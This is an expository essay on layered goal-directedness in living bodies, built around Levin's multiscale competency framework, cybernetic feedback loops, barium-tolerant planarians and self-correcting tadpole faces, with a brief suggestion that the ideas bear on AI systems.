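# Nested goal-directed subsystems: layered agency in living bodies and what it suggests about the parts of AI systems

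## The claim and the background it needs

Salamanders can regrow a lost limb. Wherever the limb is cut, cells near the wound multiply and rebuild what is missing, and they stop when the limb is complete. It is hard to see how they stop at the right point, because the finished limb is far larger than any single cell.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has built a general theory around cases like this one. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) treats the complete limb as a goal that the cells pursue together. The framework, TAME, describes a body as a stack of levels, from molecular networks through cells, tissues and organs to the whole organism, in which the parts at each level can solve their own problems. Levin calls this a multiscale competency architecture. *Collective intelligence* (McMillen and Levin, 2024) extends the stack to swarms of animals and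 stresses that the levels are nested in function as well as in structure.

Here, "goal" has the same meaning as in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. It is a state that a system works to reach or keep by correcting deviations from it. The word does not imply awareness. The claim has four premises.

1. Parts at several levels of a system have goals of their own. A single cell, for instance, keeps its internal chemistry within limits whatever the tissue around it is building.
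2. A whole can have goals that none of its parts has. The right length for a limb is a fact about the limb, and no cell has a length of that kind to regulate.
3. The whole steers its parts by deforming their option spaces. A part's option space is the set of states open to it, together with how easy each is to reach from where it is. To deform the space is to change which states are easy, so that the part's own local behaviour serves the whole.
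4. The pattern does not depend on living material, so it may apply to machines.

These premises condense a longer list of tenets in Levin's paper, and one can be false while another is true. People leaving a stadium all have goals, but the crowd may have none. A whole could also have a goal and pursue it by micromanagement, specifying every step each part takes.

Levin's example for the second premise is a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut take up the food, but no cell does both, so only the rat as a whole has learned the link between the two. McMillen and Levin add a much simpler example. In an electric field, skin cells called keratocytes crawl towards the negative electrode, while fragments of the same cells crawl towards the positive one. This is good evidence that a whole can behave differently from its parts, but weaker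 evidence about goals, since crawling in a direction need not involve correcting anything.

The fourth premise rests more on argument than on experiment. Levin argues that bioengineers can already combine living tissue with robotics in almost any proportion, and that nobody has proposed a convincing point along that range at which goals would disappear. Levin also expects artificial intelligence and swarm robotics to produce many goal-driven systems with competent parts, and warns that we have no mature science of where such systems' goals come from.

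### The feedback loop

A household thermostat has a goal in the cybernetic sense. Suppose its dial is set to 20 degrees. If its sensor measures the air at 18, the thermostat compares that reading with 20 and switches the heating on. When the reading reaches 20, it switches the heating off. The value on the dial is the setpoint, the stored value that the system compares with its present state. The whole loop consists of measuring, comparing and acting.

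What makes the loop useful is how little information it needs. If someone opens a window, the thermostat has no means of detecting the window, but the air cools and the heating runs for longer. The engineer and psychologist William Powers put this into a short formula, which Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, applies to behaviour in general. Let *d* be a disturbance and *g(d)* the change it would make, if nothing opposed it, to the quantity under control. Let *o* be the system's output and *h(o)* the change that the output makes to the same quantity. The total change is then

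Δq = g(d) + h(o),

and when control is good this sum stays close to zero. So *h(o)* is roughly equal to −*g(d)*: if the open window would cool the room by three degrees, the extra heating warms it by about three. The output mirrors the disturbance even though no part of the system measures the disturbance itself.

A thermos flask, by contrast, keeps coffee hot without holding a setpoint or making a comparison, and Levin agrees that ordinary thermodynamics covers everything it does. The thermostat is harder to classify. Many people would object that it does not really have goals or preferences. Levin replies that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from minimal versions, and that a simple self-correcting circuit is an ideal candidate for one. He calls it the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. His reply shows that some simple precursor must have existed, but not that the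 thermostat is that precursor. That further claim relies partly on the cybernetic definition. This matters less for the biology than it might seem, because the definition picks out a real difference between devices that correct themselves toward a setpoint and devices that do not.

Changing what a mechanical clock does requires reworking its gears, but a person can change what a thermostat does by turning the dial, without understanding the boiler. Levin asks whether an experimenter could similarly change a body's setpoint for anatomy without altering its genes.

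In a growing body, the setpoint would be a target morphology, the anatomy at which growth, repair or remodelling stops. Cells would have to measure the present shape, compare it with a stored pattern, and act by dividing, moving or dying. A thermostat's sensor and dial are easy to locate, but their counterparts in a limb would have to be found, and on a rival account they do not exist. According to Levin, most biologists treat the building of a body as the outcome of many local chemical rules running in parallel, with no stored picture of the result. The fact that growth stops does not decide between the two accounts, because a process can stop without a setpoint, as a candle does when its wax runs out. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to disturb the system and observe what it does next.

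### Cells, voltages and bodies

A cell, the smallest unit of life, is watery fluid and molecular machinery inside a thin, fatty membrane. Its genes are stretches of DNA, most of which carry instructions for making proteins. Nearly all the cells of a body carry the same genes, and a skin cell differs from a nerve cell mainly in which genes it uses. When a cell makes the product that a gene encodes, this is called gene expression. Some of these products switch other genes on or off, so genes form networks, which are among the "molecular networks" at the bottom of Levin's stack.

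The fluid on both sides of the membrane contains ions, which are atoms or molecules that carry an electric charge, such as sodium, potassium and chloride. Ions cross the membrane through ion channels, which are proteins that form pores. Many of these channels can open and close. Other proteins, called pumps, use energy to push ions across. Together, the channels and pumps create a membrane voltage, a difference in electric potential between the inside and the outside of the cell. At rest, the inside is usually negative by several hundredths of a volt. When the difference shrinks, biologists say the cell has depolarised.

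All cells have a voltage across their membranes. In nerve cells it changes within milliseconds, but in other tissues the changes involved in growth take minutes or hours. Levin points out that many different mixtures of ions and arrangements of open and closed ion channels produce the same voltage. A cell whose behaviour depends on its voltage therefore responds the same way to all the chemical conditions that produce a given voltage.

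Neighbouring cells can also share their electrical state through gap junctions, which are channels that join the cells' interiors and let ions and small molecules pass. A hormone, by contrast, typically arrives from outside the cell and acts on a receptor. Gap junctions and some ion channels both respond to voltage and affect it, so a brief change in voltage can alter the channels, and the new state can then persist after the original cause has gone. A sheet of connected cells could in principle hold a pattern in this way without any change to its genes.

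An embryo is an organism in early development, and in animals it usually starts as one fertilised egg that divides repeatedly. Morphogenesis is how cells build the shape of a body or organ, and regeneration is the rebuilding of a lost part. Levin hypothesises that patterns of voltage across tissues, maintained by ion channels and spread by gap junctions, store some of the information about what shape to build. Gene networks, chemical signals and mechanical forces act alongside these patterns. Levin presents the voltage patterns as one especially clear example, not as the only mechanism.

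### Koestler, Simon and Powers

Little of the basic picture is new. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) traces the philosophy behind this picture back at least to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, and then through the theoretical biologists Humberto Maturana, Francisco Varela, Howard Pattee and Robert Rosen. Three other writers supply parts of the picture that are easier to understand one at a time.

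The novelist and essayist Arthur Koestler introduced the word "holon" in 1967 for something that is both a whole and a part. *Free Will in a Hierarchic Context* derives it from the Greek *holos*, whole, with an ending that suggests a particle. *Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)* (Koestler, 1969) describes an organism as a hierarchy of such semi-autonomous units. Each follows fixed rules but has some freedom of strategy within them, and a simple signal from a higher level can trigger a complicated routine in a lower one. Koestler also wrote that the arrangement may fail if a part escapes the control of the whole or if the whole erodes the independence of its parts.

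Koestler's concept of the holon already contains much of Levin's picture, including the application to embryos, since he counted the regions of an embryo that develop as units among the holons. But the concept is broad enough to include organelles, habits, words and nations, because a stable structure or rule-governed behaviour is enough to qualify. A holon need not correct deviations from anything, so it need not have a goal.

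Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and decision-making, used a story about two watchmakers to explain why complex things come in levels (*The Architecture of Complexity*, 1962). The watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. If the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption loses him only the unit he is working on.

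Suppose the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a break with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora must complete 111 assemblies for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, and Hora loses about five. Simon multiplies these ratios and concludes that Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long. His figure is a little rough because it counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most attempts succeed and use all ten. The exact expected times differ by a factor of about 2,000. The correction doesn't affect Simon's argument, because he did not treat the number as a serious estimate for evolution. He drew only the qualitative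 conclusion that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build from.

The argument requires only stability, though. Hora's subassemblies hold together when he stops to answer the telephone, but they don't correct a bent gear. Simon defines a hierarchy as a system of subsystems that themselves have subsystems, which is so general that it includes a diamond.

The idea of goals comes in with Powers, who stacked feedback loops on top of one another. In one of his examples, a soldier stands with an arm held straight down. A sideways push that should swing the arm about 30 degrees moves it only one degree, because the muscles push back to control the arm's position. When the soldier points at a passing helicopter, the arm still resists a quick shove, but over several seconds it drifts upward and sideways as the helicopter approaches. Why doesn't the loop that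 holds the arm in place counteract this drift?

Powers answers that a second, slower loop compares the arm's direction with the line of sight to the helicopter and outputs a new setpoint for the arm. The slower loop sends no commands about force. The lower loop works as before, but with a different target, and corrects for gusts and shoves by itself. This is a precise case of a higher level steering a lower one without micromanagement, and it is the closest precursor of Levin's third premise. Deforming an option space is a broader idea, however, because a part's options can change while its setpoint stays the same.

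### What Levin adds

Powers was explaining the behaviour of whole animals, and the loops in the soldier example run through nerves and muscles. Levin applies the same scheme to tissues with no nervous system, which requires a broader idea of moving towards a goal. Fields and Levin define a "space" as any collection of states with some measure of how similar or distant they are. A cell can therefore move through the space of possible gene expression patterns, and a group of cells through the space of possible anatomies, much as an animal moves across a field.

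Levin also proposes how new, larger goals arise. When gap junctions connect cells, all three steps of the feedback loop grow, so the group can measure conditions over a wider area, store a more complicated setpoint, and act on the scale of an organ. The highest setpoints in Powers's scheme are inherited conditions for survival, whereas in Levin's, loops that each regulate one cell can merge into a loop that regulates anatomy. They can also separate again, and on this view cancer is partly a case of cells dropping out of the larger loop. Levin's proposal is easier to test than Koestler's because the links it proposes are physical channels. Experimenters can block them, open them or add new ones, and see whether the anatomy changes as predicted.

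Levin, like Simon, concludes that a body's parts can speed up evolution, but for a different reason. Levin's competent parts repair errors, while Hora's only survive interruptions. Suppose a mutation displaces an animal's mouth but improves something elsewhere in the body. If development follows a fixed series of steps, the displaced mouth may kill the animal, and the improvement is lost. If the tissues of the face can move the mouth back into place, natural selection can act on the improvement.

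The title of Levin's paper suggests a much broader claim than this. Levin holds that cognition comes in degrees with no sharp lower boundary, and suggests, provisionally, that consciousness does too. But he also says that one can explore the hypotheses about bioelectric networks and evolution without accepting the framework's "minds everywhere" commitments. McMillen and Levin likewise make no claims about first-person experience in groups of cells. A reader who thinks that a salamander's stump has no more of a mind than a thermostat can still ask whether the stump's cells share a stored target, and what would happen if someone changed that target.

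The vocabulary does not always reflect this separation. When tissue far from its setpoint releases a signal that prompts neighbouring cells to change, Levin describes a sub-agent spreading its "unhappiness". An experimenter can look for the signal, block it and record what the neighbours do, whichever description proves better.

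## What it means for a part to have a goal of its own

An observer who disturbs a system to find out whether it has a goal needs to know which responses count as evidence of one. Philosophers usually start from two properties. Persistence is the tendency to return to a state, or to a path towards it, after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same state from different starting points.

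Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a homing torpedo that follows the sound of a ship. If a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone, which shows persistence. It also finds the ship whether the crew fires it from the south or from the west, which shows plasticity. They calculated both properties for bacteria swimming towards an attractive chemical and for a person following a gradient of heat. They score persistence by how much more often than chance a system moves towards its goal. They don't use chance as the baseline for plasticity, because a random walk in one or two dimensions eventually gets everywhere if nothing blocks it. Instead, they measure how much longer the journey becomes as the starting point moves further away, and compare that with a perfect seeker, which would go straight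 to the goal.

The two scores seem partly independent, and Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has more than one component. They also warn that the scores alone cannot establish that a system has a goal.

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), proposed a more demanding test. He took the pursuit of ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind. Iron filings drawn toward a magnet will press against a card placed in between and stay there, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo's end stays fixed while his path varies, so the test depends on how a system responds to an obstacle. James meant it as a test for mind, though he thought the boundary of the mental was vague, and it works just as well for finding out only whether a system has a goal.

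### Equilibria, functions, modules and procedures

A goal has to be something that a system can fail to reach. Of the things that resemble goals without being goals, an equilibrium is the easiest to mistake for one. Many writers have defined goals as attractors, the mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object that this definition leaves no room for error. If any state in which a system comes to rest were its goal, the main goal of every living thing would be to die, and no system could ever fail.

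A biological function is what a part contributes to the organism. Biologists disagree about whether functions come from a history of natural selection or from a part's present role in keeping the organism going. On either view, tooth enamel has the function of protecting the tooth. But it has no goal of its own, since it contains no living cells, measures nothing and cannot repair itself.

A module is a part that works largely independently of the rest. Like the watchmaker's subassemblies in Simon's story, it doesn't have to correct errors.

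A triggered procedure, or subroutine, is harder to distinguish from a goal because it often ends in a useful result. A washing machine finishes its programme and stops whether or not the clothes are clean. *Pharmacological or genetic targeting of Transient Receptor Potential (TRP) channels* describes scrunching, an escape movement in small freshwater flatworms called planarians, as stereotyped, meaning that it takes the same form whichever stimulus triggers it. Barandiaran and Rama suggest looking at what a system does after it fails. A goal-directed system adjusts its method, tries a different one, or gives up and turns to something else that serves the same wider purpose. Repeating the same action indefinitely, as a faulty washing machine does, counts against a goal. So does simply halting, since a designer may have specified the halt in advance.

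### From a ball to a gene network

A ball in a bowl has both persistence and plasticity. If someone pushes it, it rolls back to the bottom, and it reaches the bottom from any point on the side. The philosopher Ernest Nagel did not count the ball as goal-directed because he required a goal-directed system to have several parts, so that when a disturbance changes one part, others change to compensate. The torpedo's sensors and rudder do this, but the ball has no such parts. James's test excludes the ball too, since a dent in the side of the bowl will trap it permanently.

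A thermos flask does worse than the ball. If someone adds cold milk to the coffee, the coffee stays cooler, because the flask slows every change in temperature, including a return to the original one.

A thermostat has persistence and plasticity in a space of temperatures instead of places, and it meets Nagel's condition. It does poorly on James's test because it keeps signaling for heat even when the boiler is broken. A controller that switched to an electric heater would do better, so even household devices differ in how well they do on the test. Levin treats how to describe a system as a practical matter. Turning the dial is enough to control a thermostat, but a trainer can control an animal with rewards, and a person may change course after hearing an argument. Crediting a thermostat with hopes would not help anyone predict or control it.

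The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. It compares the present concentration of a chemical with that of a moment earlier and tumbles less often when the level is rising, so on average it drifts towards the source. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, counts this comparison across time as a simple kind of memory. The bacterium can start from the edge of the dish or from near the middle, and it recovers when small currents deflect it. It cannot plan a detour, but it can make a kind of mistake that the ball cannot, by swimming towards some chemicals that resemble food but that it cannot digest.

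Gene networks are the hardest case. Suppose a protein switches off its own gene, so that the gene makes less of the protein when there is too much and more when there is too little. The protein level recovers from disturbances in both directions, yet no separate component stores a setpoint. The level depends on how tightly the protein binds to the DNA and how fast the cell breaks it down. The circuit resembles a thermostat more than a ball only if one counts such reactions as measuring and acting. By Nagel's criterion, it has a very minimal goal. Larger networks often just settle into one of several stable patterns, as a ball settles into one of several hollows.

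Some simulated gene networks can also learn. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes work in which researchers stimulated two input genes together, one of which already triggered a response. Afterwards, the other gene triggered the response on its own, much as a bell came to make Pavlov's dogs salivate. This is evidence of memory but not yet of a goal, because a network can link two inputs without working to reach any particular state.

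### The flatworms that grew barium-proof heads

A more striking case comes from a real animal, the planarian, which can regrow almost any missing part, including its head. In 2019 Emmons-Bell and colleagues put *Dugesia japonica* planarians in a weak solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels that carry potassium across cell membranes, and nerve cells depend heavily on potassium. Within 72 hours about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. After about 15 days, while the worms were still in barium, a bud of new tissue appeared at the wound. By day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium.

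After 30 days in fresh water, the worms had lost their tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within 24 hours. The cells had therefore changed which genes they used without permanently changing the genes themselves. Emmons-Bell and colleagues measured RNA, the copies that cells make of active genes, and found changes in roughly 2,700 of about 138,000 sequences (1.98%). One newly active gene makes an ion channel called TRPMα, and inhibiting channels of this type removed the tolerance. Several genes for innexins, the proteins that form gap junctions in worms, became much less active.

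Fields and Levin call the 2,700 affected sequences a handful, which understates the number, though they are a small fraction of the total. They argue that planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so evolution cannot have prepared them for it. The worms' cells also turn over too slowly to adapt as bacteria do, where random variants arise and a rare survivor repopulates the colony. Somehow the cells found a workable pattern of gene activity among an astronomical number of possible ones. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) also describes a built-in response to barium as unlikely.

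This argument rules out an evolved response to barium itself, but not to the kind of trouble barium causes, a possibility Fields and Levin raise themselves. Many things besides barium can depolarise a tissue. If cells respond to the change in voltage rather than its cause, one inherited set of gene changes could deal with all of them. The worms' cells might be responding to barium as they would to excitotoxicity, the damage that overstimulation does to nerve cells. Scrunching shows that planarians already have at least one standard response to many different triggers.

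More recent data bear on the question. The 2019 study pooled RNA from several worms, so its average could have hidden several different solutions. It also lacked a control for the changes that come with regrowing any head. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium and sequenced 12 that had regrown their heads without dividing. Compared with intact worms in plain water, 132 of 39,721 genes had changed their activity. Of these, 42 had also changed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium, so regeneration alone may account for about a third. Some of the others are immune genes, which may have responded to microbes growing on the remains of the old heads. But the list also includes genes for ion channels and pumps, as one would expect if the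 cells were restoring their electrical balance. (The two studies' totals are not directly comparable, because the earlier one sequenced heads and the later one whole worms.)

Ten of the 12 worms shared one pattern of gene activity. The other two had a different pattern, but two worms are too few to establish a second solution. Worms living in groups of 30 differed consistently from isolated ones in only two transcripts, so the worms did not need each other to find a solution. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data don't fit the idea that there are many solutions and each animal finds its own.

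That result makes an open-ended search less likely. If many patterns would work and each worm's cells tried them at random, the worms should have ended up with different patterns. An inherited response would produce the same pattern in each worm, and so would a search that nearly always leads to the same answer, especially as the worms were clones. The evidence cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because the researchers sequenced only worms that had recovered. Sequencing also kills the worm, so they could not follow what its cells had tried along the way.

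A third explanation is that a cell, like a thermostat, keeps adjusting its production of channels until its voltage returns to normal. It would not need to detect the barium itself, search through thousands of genes or have a ready-made programme. Normal voltage would then be the cell's goal in the cybernetic sense. One could apply James's test by inhibiting TRPM channels from the first day of barium exposure. A fixed programme that relies on TRPMα should fail, while cells that are correcting their voltage might still become tolerant by using other channels.

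### How efficient is the search?

Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the worms' recovery as a search and try to measure how good it is. They describe a problem by the states a system can occupy, the moves between them, the constraints that forbid some moves, a way of scoring the states, and how far ahead the system can look. Their measure of efficiency is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the expected cost for the organism to reach a goal state and τ_blind is the expected cost for a random walk under the same constraints. A K of zero means that the organism does no better than chance, and each additional whole number means that it does ten times better. The cost can be energy, but both of their worked examples use time.

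One example is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, crawling 100 micrometres (about ten cell lengths) towards a chemical signal. From measurements of its random movement, Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an unguided cell would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the guided journey at 100 seconds, which makes K about 2.2, but that time looks too short. By their own figures, the amoeba puts out an extension of 3 micrometres about every 15 seconds. At that pace the trip would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5, so the amoeba would still be much faster than an unguided cell.

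The flatworm's score is about 21, and it rests on much weaker assumptions. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten genes out of the 2,700 that responded, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If each of 100,000 stem cells tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so the ratio is roughly 10²¹.

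They call this baseline very conservative, and in one respect it is, since the blind searcher looks only at genes already known to respond. But they assume there are ten genes to find, and K depends heavily on that number. With three genes, the same calculation gives a K of about 3. With two, blind search would take 45 days and K would be about 0.1, hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, K would fall by six.

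Another problem is that the blind searcher gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose instead that each correct change helps a little and the cells keep whatever helps. Each of the ten steps then has at most 2,700 options, which 100,000 cells could test in one 30-hour cycle. Ten cycles would take twelve and a half days, about a third of the time the worms needed. The cells would need some way to share what they had found, but the procedure wouldn't require much intelligence.

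Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as reliable as its baseline, but say that calculating it requires researchers to state such assumptions openly. They also anticipate the objection that organisms obviously outperform blind search, and reply that a number lets researchers compare species and run statistical tests. This is fair when two systems face the same task with the same baseline. However, K cannot show what kind of process the barium experiment revealed, because an inherited programme that went straight to the answer would score highly without searching. K also cannot identify the goal, because whoever calculates it must first specify the goal states.

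### How large is the goal?

A system can be very good at reaching a small goal, so Levin also compares agents by the size of their goals. In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it or be affected by it. Levin defines a "cognitive light cone" as the most distant events in space and time that a system can measure and try to regulate. A tick's cone covers its immediate surroundings, with little memory or anticipation. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about events two weeks ahead or several miles away. A person may plan decades ahead and on the scale of the planet.

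Several cones can overlap in one body, one for each level that has goals. Levin points out that some tissues maintain an organ for much longer than any of their cells lives. If the organ's condition is a goal, the group of cells pursues it for longer than any single cell could.

The concept is useful for describing such differences, but it is only loosely quantitative, and its definition has changed. In 2019 Levin defined a system's cone to include whatever the system attempted to regulate, and he mentioned people who worry about the ultimate fate of the sun. Chis-Ciure and Levin define the cone by the scale of the goal that a system can reliably achieve, which excludes the fate of the sun and makes many human cones much smaller. Under either definition, an observer has to know a system's goals before drawing its cone.

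### Goals and self-maintenance

Whether a bacterium makes a mistake when it swims towards a chemical it can't digest depends on its goal. If the goal is simply a higher concentration of that chemical, the bacterium has succeeded. To say that it has failed, we need a reason to think it was after food.

Barandiaran and Rama find the reason in self-maintenance. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it falls apart, and each part relies on the others to do their share. The heart ought to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, lungs and vessels depend on this to maintain themselves and the whole body. An animal's habits likewise support one another, and together they make up a way of life that the animal has to sustain. Particular goals serve this end, either directly or through other goals. In their example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The fridge has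 none, so the guest tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. If every source failed, the guest would have to give up the ginger ale and find another way to feel at ease at the party.

On this account a thermostat has no goal of its own, because a cold room makes the owner suffer but does not make the thermostat fall apart. This standard is stricter than the cybernetic one, which is enough for the claim about nested goals. But it distinguishes a goal that matters to the system from one that matters only to its designer or user, which persistence and plasticity do not. Barandiaran and Rama work out their requirements for animals with nerves and muscles. Applying them to single cells goes beyond their argument, but it seems a natural extension because a cell also makes its own parts.

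The levels of a body do not all pass the same tests.

| Level | Persistence and plasticity | Changes its means when one fails | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene network | Some networks | Little evidence | No, the cell supplies its materials |
| Cell | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Tissue or organ | Some, during repair | Possibly, as in the barium case | Only with the rest of the body |
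| Whole animal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cells do better on James's test than the bacterium's swimming suggests. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose, it can switch on genes for digesting lactose and keep up its energy supply by other means. Evolution provided those genes, so an organism can change its means without inventing new ones. Likewise, the flatworms' new heads could serve a goal even if the worms inherited the response that built them.

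Goals are most doubtful at the level of tissues and organs. Their cells maintain themselves, and so does the whole animal, but a liver on its own soon dies. On the self-maintenance account, it may have a function without having a goal. Yet the account also makes it hard to attribute every goal to cells. In a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers die at a set stage, and the fingers separate. Those cells are not maintaining themselves, so if their death serves a goal, the goal must belong to something larger than a cell.

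## Reaching the same anatomy by different means

Much of the evidence for goals above the level of the single cell comes from bodies that turn out normal after someone has interfered with them. *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) relies on a shortened version of James's test, which defines intelligence as "the ability to reach the same goal by different means". In a growing body, the goal is an anatomy, and the means are whatever the cells do to build it, such as dividing, dying, moving or changing shape.

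### Regulative and mosaic development

In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos in seawater until some separated into single cells. He expected each cell to make half a larva. Three years earlier, Wilhelm Roux had reported half-embryos after killing one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle. At first Driesch seemed to get the same result, because each isolated cell divided as though its partner were still attached and produced an open half-sphere of cells. By the next morning the half-spheres had closed into small whole spheres, and some of these grew into small but complete larvae.

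Biologists call development regulative when it still reaches normal anatomy after parts are removed, added, moved or resized. In humans, identical twins form when an embryo from one fertilised egg splits, usually within the first two weeks, and each part builds a whole body. In 1961 Andrzej Tarkowski did the reverse, pushing pairs of early mouse embryos together, and some of the pairs developed as single mice.

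In mosaic development, by contrast, the embryo does not compensate for lost cells. If an experimenter destroys one cell of a two-cell sea squirt embryo, the other develops into roughly half a larva. The egg's contents are unevenly distributed from the start, so each cell inherits materials that commit it to particular tissues. The difference is one of degree, though, because sea urchin embryos also have limits. Their third division separates an upper tier of four cells from a lower tier, and the upper tier alone forms a hollow ball with no gut.

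Frog embryos are less mosaic than they appeared in Roux's experiment, in which he left the dead cell in place. When J. F. McClendon removed one of the two cells entirely in 1910, the other developed into a small but complete embryo. The surviving cell in Roux's experiment had evidently been responding to the dead cell beside it, so any correction an embryo makes depends on what its cells can detect nearby.

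Driesch eventually decided that no machine could do what his embryos did, since half a machine does not rebuild itself into a whole one, so he appealed to a non-physical agency he called entelechy. A thermostat shows that correcting an error does not require such an agency. But Driesch's experiment does not show what in the embryo, if anything, corresponds to the dial that sets a thermostat's target temperature.

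### Newts with enlarged cells

In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newt larvae with one to five sets of chromosomes, where two is normal. Extra sets make cells larger, but the animals and their organs stayed about the same size. According to the BioNumbers database entry *Ratio between cell number in tetraploid and cell number in diploid salamander*, a salamander with four sets has half the usual number of cells, each twice the usual size.

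The best-known example is a small kidney duct. Held (2025) reports in *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* that the duct's diameter and wall thickness stayed constant as the number of chromosome sets increased. In cross-section, each cell covered a short arc in animals with one set and a half circle in animals with five. In Levin's more dramatic version, 8 to 10 cells normally surround the tubule, but in the extreme case a single cell bends around itself to form it.

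Sources disagree on the number of cells around the duct. *What determines cell size?* (Marshall et al., 2012) gives five or six for normal animals and two for animals with five sets of chromosomes, although its caption to Fankhauser's pictures mentions "one or two nuclei". Simple geometry fits these lower counts well. A cell with five sets has about 2.5 times the normal volume, so if the wall keeps its thickness and the cells do not lengthen along the duct, each should cover 2.5 times as much of the circumference. That would reduce five or six cells to about two, and 8 to 10 cells to three or four.

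The number of cells matters because Levin's point is that the newt switches to a different mechanism. Many cells make a tube by arranging themselves around a space, whereas a single cell has to bend its internal skeleton. If two cells still form the tube together, the difference looks more like one of degree. The duct keeps its width in all three accounts, which is remarkable either way.

If the brain's anatomy is a target, reaching it need not produce normal behaviour. In *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) chilled frog eggs just after fertilisation so that the eggs kept a third set of chromosomes. The tadpoles' brains had normal proportions and were only slightly larger than usual, because they contained about 1.5 times fewer cells. Fewer of the cells were dividing, but the rate of cell death was unchanged. Yet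 these tadpoles swam faster than their siblings in the first second after a tap on the dish, and more slowly once they had settled down.

Compensation can also reach a limit. Marshall and colleagues describe wheat seedlings in which gamma radiation had stopped all cell division. The existing cells swelled and formed each seedling's first leaf in the correct shape, but after ten days the leaves were only about 15% of normal length.

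### Tadpoles with displaced faces

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) tested whether a face can recover after it has formed wrongly. In embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, they disabled a pump that pushes hydrogen ions across cell membranes. This changed the tissue's voltage, acidity and gene activity, and many of the tadpoles grew misshapen faces. The researchers then tracked landmarks on the faces. Over the first few months, displaced jaws and gill arches moved to normal or nearly normal positions, and their forward, backward and sideways movements differed significantly from those in a normal face.

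That result shows that a face doesn't develop by moving each organ a fixed distance in a fixed direction. If it did, an organ that started out of place would finish out of place by the same amount.

Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, deformed the face in four other ways. They exposed embryos to ethanol, to thioridazine (which blocks dopamine receptors) or to ICI 118,551 (which acts on a receptor for adrenaline). They injected a fourth group on one side with a morpholino, a synthetic strand that hinders cartilage formation. They scored the head cartilage at stage 45, when tadpoles start to feed, and at stage 49, still well before metamorphosis.

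| Treatment | Cartilage at stage 45 | Cartilage at stage 49 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No more than 10% malformed | No more than 10% malformed |
| Thioridazine | Over 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
| Ethanol | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| Morpholino | About 80% malformed | 43% malformed |
| ICI 118,551 | At least 90% severely malformed | At least 90% severely malformed |

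Staining cartilage requires dead specimens, so each stage involves different animals. The percentages could therefore have fallen because the worst cases had died. But Pinet and colleagues also followed individual thioridazine tadpoles, and most of those with misshapen eyes matched the controls by stage 50. Across the whole thioridazine group, the nostrils went from more than 10 degrees out of line to less than three.

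The corrections were patchy. One tadpole fixed the shape of one eye but not the other. In the morpholino group, the affected eye improved in shape but stayed small. The right corner of the mouth moved closer to its normal angle, but the left corner moved away from it. This is hard to explain by a single comparison between the whole face and a stored pattern, and would be easier to explain if neighbouring structures were adjusting to one another.

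A drug experiment by Pinet and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave some tadpoles pergolide, which increases dopamine signalling. Tadpoles treated with both thioridazine and pergolide still corrected their eyes but could no longer correct their nostrils, so the two corrections must depend on partly different mechanisms. Pergolide also moved the nostrils of normal tadpoles out of place. Normal nostrils therefore seem to need continual correction to stay in place, as one would expect if a feedback loop maintains their position.

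### Why some defects stay

A house can stay cold because the thermostat's sensor is faulty, the boiler is broken or somebody has turned down the dial. A facial defect could likewise persist because the tissue does not detect it, because the tissue cannot correct it or because the tissue's target has changed.

The tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551 seem to have lacked the means to reach the normal anatomy. Some of their cartilage was missing entirely, and Pinet and colleagues conclude that tadpoles at these stages can reshape existing cartilage but cannot make a missing piece.

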